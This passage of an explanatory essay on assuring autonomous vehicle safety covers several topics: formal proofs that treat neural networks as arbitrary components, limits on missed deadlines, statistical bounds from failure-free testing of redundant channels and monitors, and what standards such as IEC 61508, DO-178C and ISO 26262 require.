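A model checker needs exact rules for what each part can do, and nobody can write a complete set for a large neural network that interprets camera images. Engineers can get around this by having the model checker assume that the network could output any value at any time. If the model checker still proves that only one channel can control the steering, the result holds however badly the network performs. Miller and colleagues treated some of their system's inputs the same way.

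Such a proof does not show whether the vehicle will detect a pedestrian. If the model allows the primary and braking channels to both miss any object, the model checker will produce a counterexample in which the vehicle hits the pedestrian. To rule that out, engineers would have to define a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels and then prove that the network recognizes every pedestrian.

Another difficulty is that proofs often assume every calculation finishes on time, although computing times on modern hardware vary widely and are occasionally very long. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues point this out in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* and propose allowing only certain patterns of missed deadlines, then calculating how far the system could stray from its ideal path. For example, a rule against two misses in a row reduces the possible patterns of met and missed deadlines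 over 20 cycles from 1,048,576 to 17,711.

The controller also needs a rule for what to do after a miss, such as repeating its last command. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second with its heading 2 degrees off, and the controller repeats its steering command for two more 100 ms cycles without correcting the heading, the vehicle moves about 14 centimetres further to the side. That may be harmless in the middle of a wide lane but not beside a cyclist.

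Xu and colleagues treat a neural network as an imperfect sensor, so their method also needs a description of the network's errors. A watchdog can enforce a limit on missed deadlines by starting the backup when the system misses too many. No equally simple mechanism can enforce a limit on how badly the network misjudges a scene, so the evidence for that limit has to come from tests.

### What a clean test record proves

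To measure coincident failure, testers have to run both channels on the same inputs and count how often both fail, treating a correct response that arrives too late as a failure. Suppose they test 100,000 hazards and get these results.

| | Braking channel works | Braking channel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Primary channel works | 98,110 | 890 |
| Primary channel fails | 890 | 110 |

Each channel fails 1,000 times, so they would fail together about ten times if their failures were independent. They actually fail together 110 times, which gives a correlation, *r*, of about 0.1. With only 1,000 hazards, the testers would expect to see the channels fail together about once and would have a one-in-three chance of never seeing it.

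Testers who see no failures can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. To show that the rate is no higher than one failure in 100,000 at this confidence level, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 470,000 trials in total.

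The same calculation applies to a monitor. If it catches all 50 of the primary channel's known errors, its true miss rate could still be about 6%, even if those errors are representative of those that occur in use.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 300,000 in a little over eight hours, but most are nearly identical to the one before. This problem is worse for timing faults. In the brake assistant that Menard and colleagues tested, the alignment of the timers at the start seemed to affect the whole run, so their two million frames were closer to 20 trials for this fault.

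A long record without a failure does not rule out a serious fault. The 8.7 million flights without a known triple failure like the one on flight CI202 supported an upper limit of about one such failure per 2.9 million landings, so a fault that appears once in nine million landings would be consistent with that record.

A clean record is also weak evidence of reliability if nobody would have noticed a failure. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft that was already in service when engineers fitted extra recording equipment for a weapons test. The engineers discovered that all its computers had failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had kept flying during the interruption, and the pilot had not noticed.

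### What the standards require

Ashmore and colleagues reviewed several safety standards and found no standard way to assess how much protection a design gives against common software failures. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires developers to analyse common causes of failure and take effective measures against any credible ones. Its 2010 edition suggests techniques such as diverse monitors, but states that no formula for combining them suits every application.

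DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires separated software components not to affect one another's code, inputs, outputs or stored data. It treats diverse programs as extra protection beyond its other requirements, because developers usually can't measure how different the programs are. This is sensible, given how often separately written programs have failed together in experiments. A US military handbook sets a stricter requirement for some flight systems, a common failure probability of one in a billion or another figure set by the buyer. But it accepts fault trees and hazard analysis as verification, and those methods depend on someone having thought of the fault.

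The standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, also requires an analysis of dependent failures. Its 2018 edition lists incorrect synchronization among the ways one software component can interfere with another. Newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and ED-324/ARP6983 for aviation, deal specifically with AI.

Separation rules address only part of the timing problem, because skew can cause a false trip even between channels that never interfere with each other.
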